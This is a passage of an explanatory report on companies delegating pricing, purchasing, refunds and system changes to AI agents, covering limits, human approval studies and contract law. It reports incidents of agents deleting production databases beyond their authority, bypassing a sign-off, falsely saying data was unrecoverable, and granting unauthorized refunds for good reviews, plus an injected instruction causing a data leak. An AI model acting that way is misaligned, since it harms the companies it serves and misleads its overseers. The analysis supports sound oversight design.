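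Under the US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage may no longer use other landlords' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent. It may train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025) reports that the settlement also includes three years of monitoring.

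The judgment also regulates the limits customers set on RealPage's "Auto Accept" feature, which puts a recommended rent into effect without a person's approval if the rent meets certain conditions. RealPage may offer the feature only if each customer sets those conditions individually, including the largest permitted increase or decrease. Any limit on daily changes must be the same for increases and decreases. Customers must also be able to let recommendations fall below the software's price range by as much as they can rise above it. RealPage may not reward customers for accepting a recommendation or make it harder to reject one.

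The rule about equal limits matters because unequal limits can push prices up even when average demand hasn't changed. Suppose software may raise a price by 5% a day but lower it by only 2%, and demand alternates between strong and weak days. Each pair of days multiplies the price by 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029, so after twenty days the price is 33% higher. With a 5% limit in both directions, it would be about 2% lower.

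A judge approved the settlement in 2026, and RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV. Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, had separately agreed to pay several states $7 million and stop using RealPage to set rents. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal court approved a settlement worth nearly $360 million for renters. But a group of states wants to continue its own case, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

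The judgment binds only RealPage and still allows it to use public information such as advertised rents. It therefore doesn't cover what happened in the experiments, where separate agents reached high prices just by watching each other's public prices.

California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, goes further in some ways. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more parties that relies on competitors' data, public or private, to influence prices or other terms. It bans using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it bans coercing anyone to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. Two companies probably wouldn't break the law if their separate agents drifted towards the same high price without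 agreement or coercion.

Even so, a company can't treat its agent's pricing as someone else's responsibility. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official responsible for criminal antitrust enforcement, said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" (quoted by Fish and colleagues). A company that buys a pricing agent should find out whether the AI provider also serves its competitors and whether those competitors' data affects the agent's prices. It should also record what the agent could see when it made each price change. A company that builds its own agent can run two copies against each other before launch and see whether the price settles near cost or rises to the upper limit.

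## Which day-to-day operations do agents decide, and what has gone wrong?

Companies now let agents reorder stock, plan transport, compensate customers and change computer systems. Many of these decisions involve neither a purchase nor a price, so a dollar limit does little to contain the damage. An agent that deletes the bottling plant's customer database or halts a production line can cost the plant thousands of dollars without spending anything.

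### Limits without a dollar amount

The company can limit the agent's actions rather than its spending. It can forbid specific actions, cap how many customers or machines one change can affect, and require a tested way to undo the change.

The size of the cap depends on how quickly the company can undo a mistake. Suppose the plant has ten filling machines that each earn $200 an hour, and an agent adjusts their settings. If a bad setting stops the machines, the plant loses

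number of machines × hourly loss per machine × hours until the old setting is back

If it takes five hours to notice the fault and restore the old setting, the plant loses $1,000 per affected machine. A plant that will accept a $2,000 loss should let the agent change at most two machines at a time. If an alarm and a saved copy of the settings cut the delay to half an hour, a mistake on all ten machines costs only $1,000, and the plant no longer needs that limit. If nobody can restore what the agent changed, one mistake may be too many, so the action belongs on the forbidden list.

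The plant's rules might look like this:

| Decision | What the agent may do alone | Limit | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Reorder listed parts | Within 20% of the usual weekly quantity, up or down | Dropping a part |
| Transport | Choose among approved carriers and routes | Five deliveries moved per hour | Breaking a delivery promise |
| Refunds | Refund orders that delivery records show as late or lost | 40 a day | All other refunds |
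| Cancellations | Cancel orders at the customer's request | Ten an hour, with a day to reinstate them | Cancelling for the plant's own reasons |
| Machine settings | Adjust within the manufacturer's range | Two machines at a time, with old settings saved | Halting a line, except in an emergency |
| Computer systems | Change a test copy | No access to live data | Deleting anything live |

### Stock and transport

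The retailer Apparel Group runs forecasting, replenishment, pricing and shift scheduling autonomously across 85 brands and 2,500 stores, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Get to Work in Retail* (2026). Amazon's assistant for independent sellers restocks products within limits the sellers set. Trumpler and colleagues list replenishment, production scheduling and transport planning as decisions that agents carry out while people set the constraints and supervise.

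A company with 2,500 stores can limit the damage from a bad forecast by first testing a new forecasting method in 25 of them. If the method leads each store to order ten extra shirts at $8, the company spends $2,000 on shirts it doesn't need, instead of $200,000.

An upper limit on order size can't catch an order that is too small. Starbucks had this problem with a NomadGo tool that counted ingredients such as milk and syrups. Rogelberg (2026), in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*, reports that the chain dropped the tool after nine months. Starbucks sources had told Reuters that the tool often miscounted or mislabelled items and missed bottles on the shelves. A shift supervisor told Fortune that when it overcounted a product, the store didn't receive enough.

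The tool only counted, but the replenishment decisions depended on its counts. The same thing could happen at the plant. If the records show 60 filters when there are six, and the agent reorders when stock falls to 20, it won't order any. A rule that flags unusually small orders would help, and so would regular counts by hand.

A limit can still reduce the damage from bad data when the error leads to excess. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, which summarizes a CNBC report by Barbara Booth, describes a drinks manufacturer whose AI system didn't recognize holiday labels, so the company made too many cans. A rule requiring approval for production more than 10% above the weekly plan would have limited the surplus, even if nobody knew why the system was ordering more cans.

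The public evidence on transport is thinner. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Take the Controls in Supply Chains* (2026) describes a ship that detects a security risk in the Red Sea, reroutes itself around the Cape of Good Hope, reallocates stock and renegotiates delivery dates with customers, all within minutes and without human involvement. This reads more like an illustration than a report of a real voyage, and it combines decisions that need different limits. Rerouting away from danger is urgent and can be reversed later. New delivery dates are promises to customers, so a company might let the agent propose them but have a person confirm any that affect more than a few customers.

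Rebel Cheese, a vegan cheese company in Texas, uses an agent to check shipping charges, which is less risky and requires much less authority than choosing carriers. If the agent wrongly questions a bill, the company wastes some time, whereas a badly chosen carrier can ruin a shipment of cheese. The company says that its agent helped find overcharges for shipping boxes and saved $400,000 in a year, as Angelo (2026) reports in *A Mark Cuban–backed vegan cheese company trained AI to scrutinize cardboard boxes*.

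### Refunds, credits and cancellations

A limit on the size of each refund does not prevent the most likely failure, which is too many small refunds. Suppose the plant sells 1,000 cases a day online at $24 and normally refunds 2% of them. If the agent starts refunding 20%, it pays out $4,800 a day, although each refund is far below the $250 that a service representative's team leader may approve. Pausing refunds after the fortieth would limit the day's total to $960. The plant also needs a cap for each customer, or one person could collect all forty.

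The company's incentives can affect an agent's decisions as much as customers' requests do. Virtuwise's other example is a customer service agent that granted unauthorized refunds to get positive reviews. A manager who looked only at the reviews would have thought the agent was doing well. The company could have prevented this by requiring that each refund be supported by its delivery records, which the agent can't influence. It could also have tracked refunds alongside reviews.

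Companies disclose little about agents that grant refunds on their own. Anthropic's office shop is the clearest named example, and refunds there tripled after a second agent took charge of approving them. An agent inside a fixed refund workflow has much less authority because it can only start the process.

Cancelling an order costs nothing at first, so cancellations don't count against any payout limit. But if the agent wrongly cancels a restaurant's order before a holiday weekend, the plant loses its $9 profit on each case and may lose the customer. The plant could notify the customer at once and hold the stock for a day. The restaurant would probably notice the error before the plant did, and the plant would still have the stock to deliver.

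### Changes to computer systems

Engineers use agents to fix faults, run database commands and reconfigure servers. An agent can safely do a lot of this alone in a staging environment, a test copy that customers don't use, but it becomes dangerous when the agent has access to production, the live systems. Coding agents account for 67 of the 199 incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), more than any other kind of agent. That may partly be because programmers were early adopters and often post about what went wrong.

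Press coverage sometimes attributes outages to AI when no agent made the decision. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) links outages in November 2026 to faulty patches for security flaws that AI had found. Those cases don't show what happens when a company gives an agent authority over its systems.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent could still change the application's live database, and it deleted it. Fortune (2025) reports that this wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

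The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. He tried anyway and wrote that "the rollback did work", in a post that LatestLY reproduces. The loss was temporary, but it might have become permanent if he had believed the agent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from production databases, improved its restore system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Separating the databases is the most important of these changes, because it protects live data even if the agent ignores a freeze.

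### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. In April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment. According to the founder's account (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for managing web domains. The volume held the production database, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so one command deleted them all in nine seconds.

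The most recent backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their reservations. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that deletions through Railway's website already had a 48-hour grace period, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. Railway now applies the grace period to both and also delays the deletion of backups.

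Railway already knew about this difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a deletion eleven days before the one at PocketOS, a Railway employee explains it to another customer. The difference mattered little for people working through the website, but once agents began sending commands directly, the protection missed many of the deletions it was meant to cover.

Crane says that Railway offered no way to restrict what a token could do, while Railway says that narrower tokens existed but its setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, a token for managing domains could delete a production database. The agent was also reckless to delete a volume to fix a credential mismatch, but the command would have failed with a properly restricted token.

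### Amazon's disputed outages

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, an AI coding tool, had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025. The newspaper's sources said that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to GeekWire's summary. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 incidents, adds that Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a required two-person sign-off.

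Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a role with misconfigured access, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It said the interruption affected only one of 39 regions and only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production. It also denied the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

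These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's reply doesn't address whether Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's sources don't deny that Kiro's access was too broad. A person with the same role could have done the same damage. That is a reason to restrict the role before giving it to an agent, but it doesn't show that the agent's choice was sound.

Amazon's online store had several outages in March 2026. An internal document at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it, according to Fortune (2026), citing the *Financial Times*. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon updated its internal guidance afterwards, and denied introducing new approval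 requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

In this case a person made the change, so limiting the agent's authority would not have prevented the error. But Amazon also says its systems let the error affect more than it should have. A cap on how much of the store one change can affect would have reduced the damage, whether an engineer or an agent made the change.

### Which losses a tighter limit would have prevented

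These cases had three main causes: overly broad access, a poor decision within proper authority, and bad data. Replit and PocketOS hadn't given the agents permission to delete live data, but the agents' access allowed it.

| Case | Main cause | Effect of a tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Access too wide | Would have prevented the deletion |
| PocketOS | Access too wide, and a poor decision | Would have prevented the deletion |
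| Kiro at AWS | Access too wide, according to Amazon; a poor decision, according to press sources | An enforced second sign-off would probably have prevented it |
| Amazon's online store | Bad data | A cap on reach would have reduced the damage |
| Starbucks | Bad data | None |
| 120 eggs for a café without a stove | Poor decision within proper authority | Would only have made the order smaller |

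Wrong information and missing restrictions can also combine to cause a failure. In February 2026, a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club relied on an outdated file describing the company's servers and deleted the production database along with its automatic backups. A ban on deleting databases would have prevented the loss even with the outdated file. AWS support restored the data a day later from a copy it held internally.

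*Replication of Agentic Security Events* suggests that excessive access is a common problem but far from the only one. It attributes 27 incidents to unchecked authority, 27 to agents going beyond their task and 25 to actions on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or recipient. These make up about 40% of the catalogue, and none involved instructions planted by an attacker. The counts can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. Some catalogues also include failures that only researchers have produced. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which has 487 records, labels researcher-produced failures separately from cases in which someone was harmed.

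In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) compared restricted access with backups by applying 22 scripted mistakes to four database systems. The backup setups that the vendors recommend undid every loss of the records they tracked, but they restored the data within about ten minutes of each mistake. A company that discovers a deletion a week later also has to deal with everything its customers did in the meantime.

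Restricted access gave less consistent results in tests with six small open-weight models. The restrictions prevented agents from deleting whole tables but usually allowed them to delete individual records, which many jobs require. They eliminated the loss of original records on two of the eight systems tested and barely changed it on four others. On those four, an instruction that the researchers had hidden in the data caused between a third and a little over half of the remaining loss. Larger models might resist such instructions better, but the restrictions would still permit the deletions.

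Kaya and colleagues also planted an administrator's password in one of the tables. In 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted access, the agent found the password and used it, mostly to make a change that its own access didn't allow. That is only 0.6% of trials, but much the same thing happened at PocketOS. A company that restricts an agent's own login therefore also has to remove any other credentials the agent can read.

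In October 2026, an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish reality competition show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server, and the backup failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Testing the backup beforehand by restoring a few episodes would probably have exposed the problem.

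Software makers are also adding limits on particular actions. Since version 6.15, Prisma's database software won't run its most destructive commands without a person's consent when it detects an agent. This protection depends on recognizing the agent, so requiring consent no matter who runs the command would be safer, and would also catch engineers about to make the same mistake.

A company should tighten its agents' access before it suffers a loss. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose developers had switched off approval of individual commands because the interruptions slowed them down. Two of their agents deleted tables in production. The tables were temporary and the developers intended to rebuild them, so the company lost nothing and didn't treat the deletions as security incidents. But the same access would have let the agents delete customer records, and nothing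 outside the agents would have stopped them.

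## Does requiring human approval catch bad decisions?

Requiring approval catches some bad decisions, but usually fewer than a company would expect. In studies from 2026, reviewers caught between one in seven and three in four of the bad actions. They did worst when the bad request came after dozens of harmless ones.

### The case for approval

A supervisor who approves an agent's orders may have information the agent lacks, for example that next month the plant will scrap the pump an order is for. The approval also records who accepted the order, so an auditor knows whom to ask about it. Waiting for approval also slows the agent down, so a fault spreads less quickly.

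Software can do some of what human approval does at lower cost. A log records every order whether or not anyone approved it, and a rate limit slows the agent without using anyone's time. An approver who didn't read a request also can't explain it to an auditor. Most of the case for approval therefore rests on the approver's judgement, which is useful only to the extent that the approver catches errors.

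The worry that reviewers defer to machines long predates AI agents. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they need to step in. Later researchers found that people monitor a reliable system less closely and may accept its recommendations without checking them.

### How many bad actions reviewers catch

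*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing purchasing. Its 80 volunteers each received 12 requests from an agent handling email, documents and procurement, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people supervised an agent through a simulated day in which it tried seven things nobody had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

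Two other studies tested how well people check finished work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) planted errors in a coding agent's programs, and the automatic checks didn't reveal them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) asked people whether an agent had answered research questions correctly.

The largest test accompanied *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic's August 2026 announcement about its coding agent. According to Willison, testers worked through a session in which one permission request had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command.

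| Study | Reviewers | Bad actions or errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with basic Python or better | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 tech company employees, checking an agent that ran on GPT-4o | 39% to 65%, depending on how the screen summarized the work |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | 45% to 76%, depending on what the request showed |
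| Yan | 34 people from outside the software industry, approving every action | 60% |

Anthropic's figure is probably the best guide to a busy approval queue, because bad requests were rare in the test. According to the software vendor Hyrax, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. But the testers may have had little at stake, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it was promoting an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

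Yan's 60% is harder to interpret because some of the unrequested actions were harmless. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, a call they may well have welcomed. They refused the two unrequested purchases, the lounge pass and $12 of travel insurance, about two-thirds of the time. They spent roughly eight seconds on each request.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have checked properly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79% of the tasks where they missed the error. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Skill at the task also seemed to matter. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the errors and beginners caught 17%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience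 with AI agents made no clear difference. This evidence suggests that a plant should have someone who knows bearings approve orders for them, even if that person has never used an agent.

Reviewers who catch more bad requests also refuse more good ones. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers given a plain approval prompt caught 45% of the bad requests and refused 8% of the good ones. With the most informative screen, they caught 76% and refused 14%. If the same rates held for 1,000 orders of which 20 were wrong, reviewers using the more informative screen would catch about six more bad orders but refuse nearly 60 more good ones.

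### How programmers supervise their agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, shows what people do when they can choose how closely to supervise. Among users of Claude Code with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts to when it stops.)

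Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't mean someone caught an error. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who reach 750 sessions are also probably the ones for whom the agent works well.

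The study mostly concerns coding, because Claude Code users overwhelmingly write software. Among Anthropic's other business customers, software engineering made up nearly half of agents' actions, while finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. A purchasing manager can't test an order for bearings before sending it, the way a programmer can test code. Anthropic concludes that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, but its evidence supports this better for code than for payments.

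People seem to pay more attention to plans than to single steps. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Users who approve requests aren't necessarily careless, since most requests are probably safe, and some who reject a plan may only want to adjust it. But Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports a similar pattern across about 400,000 sessions, in which people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it.

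A manager at a plant could approve a monthly plan of what to buy, from whom and at what price. Ordinary software could then compare each order with the plan and show the manager only the orders that don't match.

### Why a signature may not mean control

Suppose the agent collects five quotes for pump parts, at $3,100, $3,300, $3,800, $4,100 and $4,400, and shows the supervisor only the last three. The supervisor compares them carefully and approves the cheapest. The plant still pays $700 more than it had to, and the supervisor couldn't have known this from the screen. The supervisor had formal authority over the purchase, but the agent had already ruled out the two lowest quotes.

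The harmful step can also come before the one a person is asked to approve. In Hossain and colleagues' example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report. The agent then asks for permission to send the auditor the report. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a careful reviewer has no reason to refuse.

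The catch rate rose from 45% to 68% when the screen listed the exact action, the user's original restriction and everything the agent had done so far. It reached 76% when the screen also stated the combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, but that further gain could be due to chance. The approach also depends on software that traces where each file came from. In a separate test, that software missed about 11% of violations, and a reviewer would get no warning about those.

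An agent's explanation can make people more confident in wrong answers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. In a further study with 12 people, a redesigned screen listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%, but people's average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

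*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. Some requests also contain too little information for anyone to judge. In 31 of the reports, the request showed a command but not its effect. For instance, a user who approves a routine-looking setup script permits whatever the script contains.

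A company can reduce the agent's control over what the approver sees by having separate software attach every quote received and the last price paid to the request. Park cites economic research suggesting another remedy: having someone argue the other side. For a large order, the company could ask a buyer to make the best case for a different supplier. Without measures like these, the approver may be blamed for a choice the agent made.

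### What a weak reviewer does to the threshold

In the earlier example, the threshold rose from $5,000 to $25,000 because the catch rate fell from 50% to 10%. At 5%, the rate Anthropic's testers managed late in a session, the threshold would be $50,000.

On a $20,000 order, a 2% chance of wasting half the money costs the plant $200 on average. A reviewer who catches 10% of errors saves $20 of that, which is less than the review costs. By the formula, the plant should skip the review and accept the full $200 expected loss.

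Suppose instead that doubling the spending on each review to $50 raises the catch rate from 10% to 50%. The threshold falls from $25,000 to $10,000, and reviewing a $20,000 order prevents an average of $100 in losses. An automatic comparison with the equipment list might do even better. If it halves the agent's error rate, it prevents the same average loss on that order without requiring a person to review it.

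A company that has never measured its catch rate can easily misjudge it. If it assumes 50% when the truth is 10%, it pays to review orders between $5,000 and $25,000, even though those reviews cost more than they save. It also believes it has halved its losses when it has cut them by a tenth.

### Checking a few orders in depth

Suppose a company's agents place 400 orders a day, and its managers have four hours a day to review them. The managers could pick eight orders at random and spend half an hour on each, getting an outside quote and asking the technician what is needed, rather than glancing at as many orders as they can. If a fault affects one order in five, and a check on an affected order catches it 90% of the time, the managers have about an 80% chance of finding the fault on the day it first appears.

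If only one of the 400 orders is wrong, the managers have less than a 2% chance of finding it that day, so they should review the largest orders every time and take the random sample from the rest.

Shorter checks may work better. If fifteen minutes is enough to catch 70% of errors, sixteen short checks have a 91% chance of finding the same fault. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found similar diminishing returns when Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed financial briefs containing planted errors. The model caught a third of the errors with one lookup, and additional lookups helped less. This pattern may not hold for human reviewers.

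The sample should also include orders that no software has flagged, because reviewers who read only flagged cases can't find what the monitors miss. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of American food assistance payments. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target, and adding ordinary review of other cases brought 25.

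### Reviewing orders before the supplier ships

If a supplier accepts cancellations for a day, the agent can order immediately and a manager can review the day's orders together that afternoon. This avoids the delay of waiting for approval and makes ten orders of $4,900 easier to notice.

Suppose $15 of the $25 review cost comes from the delay, so review after the order is placed costs $10, and cancelling a wrong order costs 5% of its price. A caught error then saves 45% of the price instead of 50%. With a 2% error rate and a 50% catch rate, later review is worthwhile for orders above about $2,200, compared with $5,000 for approval in advance.

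Reviewing each day's orders after the agent has placed them doesn't work for payments that nobody can recover or for suppliers that ship within the hour. The manager is no more likely to spot an error in the afternoon than in the morning, and if the manager misses a review, every order stands. To prevent that, the company could have the agent stop ordering until someone has finished reviewing the previous day's list.

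### Two approvers for large orders

If two approvers each independently catch half of all errors, together they catch 75%, so the second adds 25 percentage points. If a review costs $25 and errors would otherwise lose an average of 1% of the amount at stake, a second approval is worthwhile when more than $10,000 is at stake.

A second approver adds little if each person relaxes because the other will also look. If their individual catch rates fall to 30%, together they catch 51% of errors, about the same as one attentive person, who costs half as much. They will also miss the same errors if they both read the agent's summary. The second approver should start from the original quotes, without knowing what the first decided. Because this takes time, it suits a few large decisions a month better than a daily queue.

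### Planting bad orders to measure attention

A company can measure how often its own reviewers catch bad orders by adding false ones to the approval queue, such as an order with an inflated price or a changed bank account. Separate software has to block these orders even if someone approves them.

One planted order a day takes only a few minutes to review, but the measurement is slow. If approvers catch 12 of 20 in a month, the estimated catch rate is 60%, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The result also covers only the kinds of error the company thought to plant. Approvers who learn to look for strange bank accounts may still miss an unnecessary order at a fair price. They may also resent the test, so the company should tell them in advance that it plants orders. It should use the results to improve the screen or reduce the queue before it blames anyone.

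Planted errors may not keep people alert for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. These samples are small, and overall, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

Telling approvers how they did may help more. Participants in the same study saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and their catch rate rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of the improvement. Their confidence hardly changed, so a company should keep measuring the catch rate even when approvers feel sure they are reading everything.

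## Is a company bound by a deal that no human approved?

A company is usually bound by a deal that its AI agent made without human approval. A supplier generally can't see whether a person approved a purchase order, and in the United States and many other countries the contract doesn't depend on that approval. The law treats the order as the act of the company that used the agent. Cases in which the agent exceeded its limit are harder, and they depend mostly on what the supplier knew.

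### A contract that nobody intended

A contract is an agreement, which normally means that one side intends to make an offer and the other intends to accept it. Suppose the bottling plant's agent orders bearings at 3 a.m. and the supplier's software accepts. Nobody at either firm knows about the order, so it is hard to say who agreed to it.

Courts in common-law countries such as the United States and England avoid most of this puzzle because they judge agreement by what a reasonable person in the supplier's position would have understood from the plant's words and conduct, not by what anyone at the plant was thinking. That is why a signature usually binds someone who didn't read the contract.

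Courts applied the same reasoning to machines long before AI agents existed. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English case about an automatic car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money. The owner doesn't need to know that a particular driver has arrived. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a US appeals court held an insurer to a lapsed policy that its computer had reinstated.

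On this view, the plant forms the necessary intention when it sets up the agent and lets it send orders. The argument is more strained for an AI agent than for a ticket machine that sells parking at a posted price, because the agent might accept a three-year service contract that nobody at the plant had considered. Kern argues in *From Code to Consent* that earlier international texts on electronic commerce fall short because they don't deal with this autonomy.

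### Why an AI agent isn't an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for someone else, called the principal, under that principal's control. The agent owes the principal loyalty and can be sued for breaking its duties. Software can't agree to such a relationship, owns nothing and can't be sued. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that courts often follow, therefore treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. US statutes use the term "electronic agent", but only for a program that acts without a person's review.

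The company therefore can't tell an unpaid supplier to pursue the agent instead. The law needs a rule of attribution, which treats an automated system's act as that of the person or company using it.

An AI provider, unlike its software, is a legal person and can be an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a US court in 2024 allowed a claim to go ahead that a provider of job-applicant screening software had acted as the employer's agent.

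### The American statutes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a text that the Uniform Law Commission wrote in 1999 for US states to adopt. Every state except New York, which has its own law on electronic signatures, has done so. Section 14 has three rules:

- Two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the resulting terms.
- An electronic agent and a person can form a contract, for example when the person clicks a button knowing that this will complete a purchase.
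- Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

Under section 14, the 3 a.m. order can be a contract, and section 9 determines whose contract it is. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Under the official comments, the acts of a person's electronic agent count as that person's own. The drafters were thinking of programs that follow preset rules, but they also foresaw software that could learn and act autonomously, and they expected courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

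Under the federal E-SIGN Act (2000), which covers interstate and foreign commerce, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party being held to the deal. Whether the action is attributable to that party depends on other law.

Neither statute makes a contract valid if it is defective for some other reason. The onion futures deal that Anthropic's shop agents nearly made would have been illegal even if they had validly agreed to it.

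### The UNCITRAL model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law is a template that has no force until a country enacts it. The Model Law expressly covers systems with unpredictable output. Its core rule, which matches the American one, is that a contract isn't invalid just because no person reviewed the steps that formed it.

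Its attribution rule is more detailed. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing orders, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the rule attributes an order to whoever uses the system to place it. An unexpected result alone does not prevent attribution.

It may not be obvious who the user is. Suppose an AI provider runs the plant's agent on its own servers, but the plant chose the list of parts, set the spending limit and received the bearings. UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) lists factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited from the action. These facts all point to the plant, except that running the servers might point to the provider. The plant may still have a claim against the provider, but that is separate from whether it owes the supplier.

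An optional article adds an exception to the rule. The supplier can't rely on an order if the plant could not reasonably have expected it *and* the supplier knew, or should have known, that the plant didn't expect it. The first condition may be difficult to meet. Blycha and colleagues argue that after so many published incidents, a company should foresee that an agent may exceed its instructions. They are writing about liability for harm, but a supplier could make much the same argument about an order.

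The drafters also considered a rule for determining what a company intended when its system acted alone. One suggestion was to look at how the company had designed the system and the circumstances in which it had deployed it. The drafters left the question to judges, so the answer may differ even among countries that adopt the model law.

There is no sign yet that any country has adopted UNCITRAL's 2024 model law. The table of enactments that UNCITRAL (2026) published in September has no column for it, while UNCITRAL counts 88 states with legislation based on or influenced by its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce. Adoption may speed up. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, the Commonwealth has written a model law on digital trade to help its members enact the newer UNCITRAL texts, including the 2024 law. For now, companies outside the United States have to rely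 on national contract law and older statutes on electronic commerce.

### A $20,000 order against a $5,000 limit

Suppose the plant's agent has an internal limit of $5,000, but a clerk mistypes the limit in the policy check and the agent orders $20,000 worth of pump parts. The plant refuses to pay. A useful starting point is what would happen if a human buyer had placed the order.

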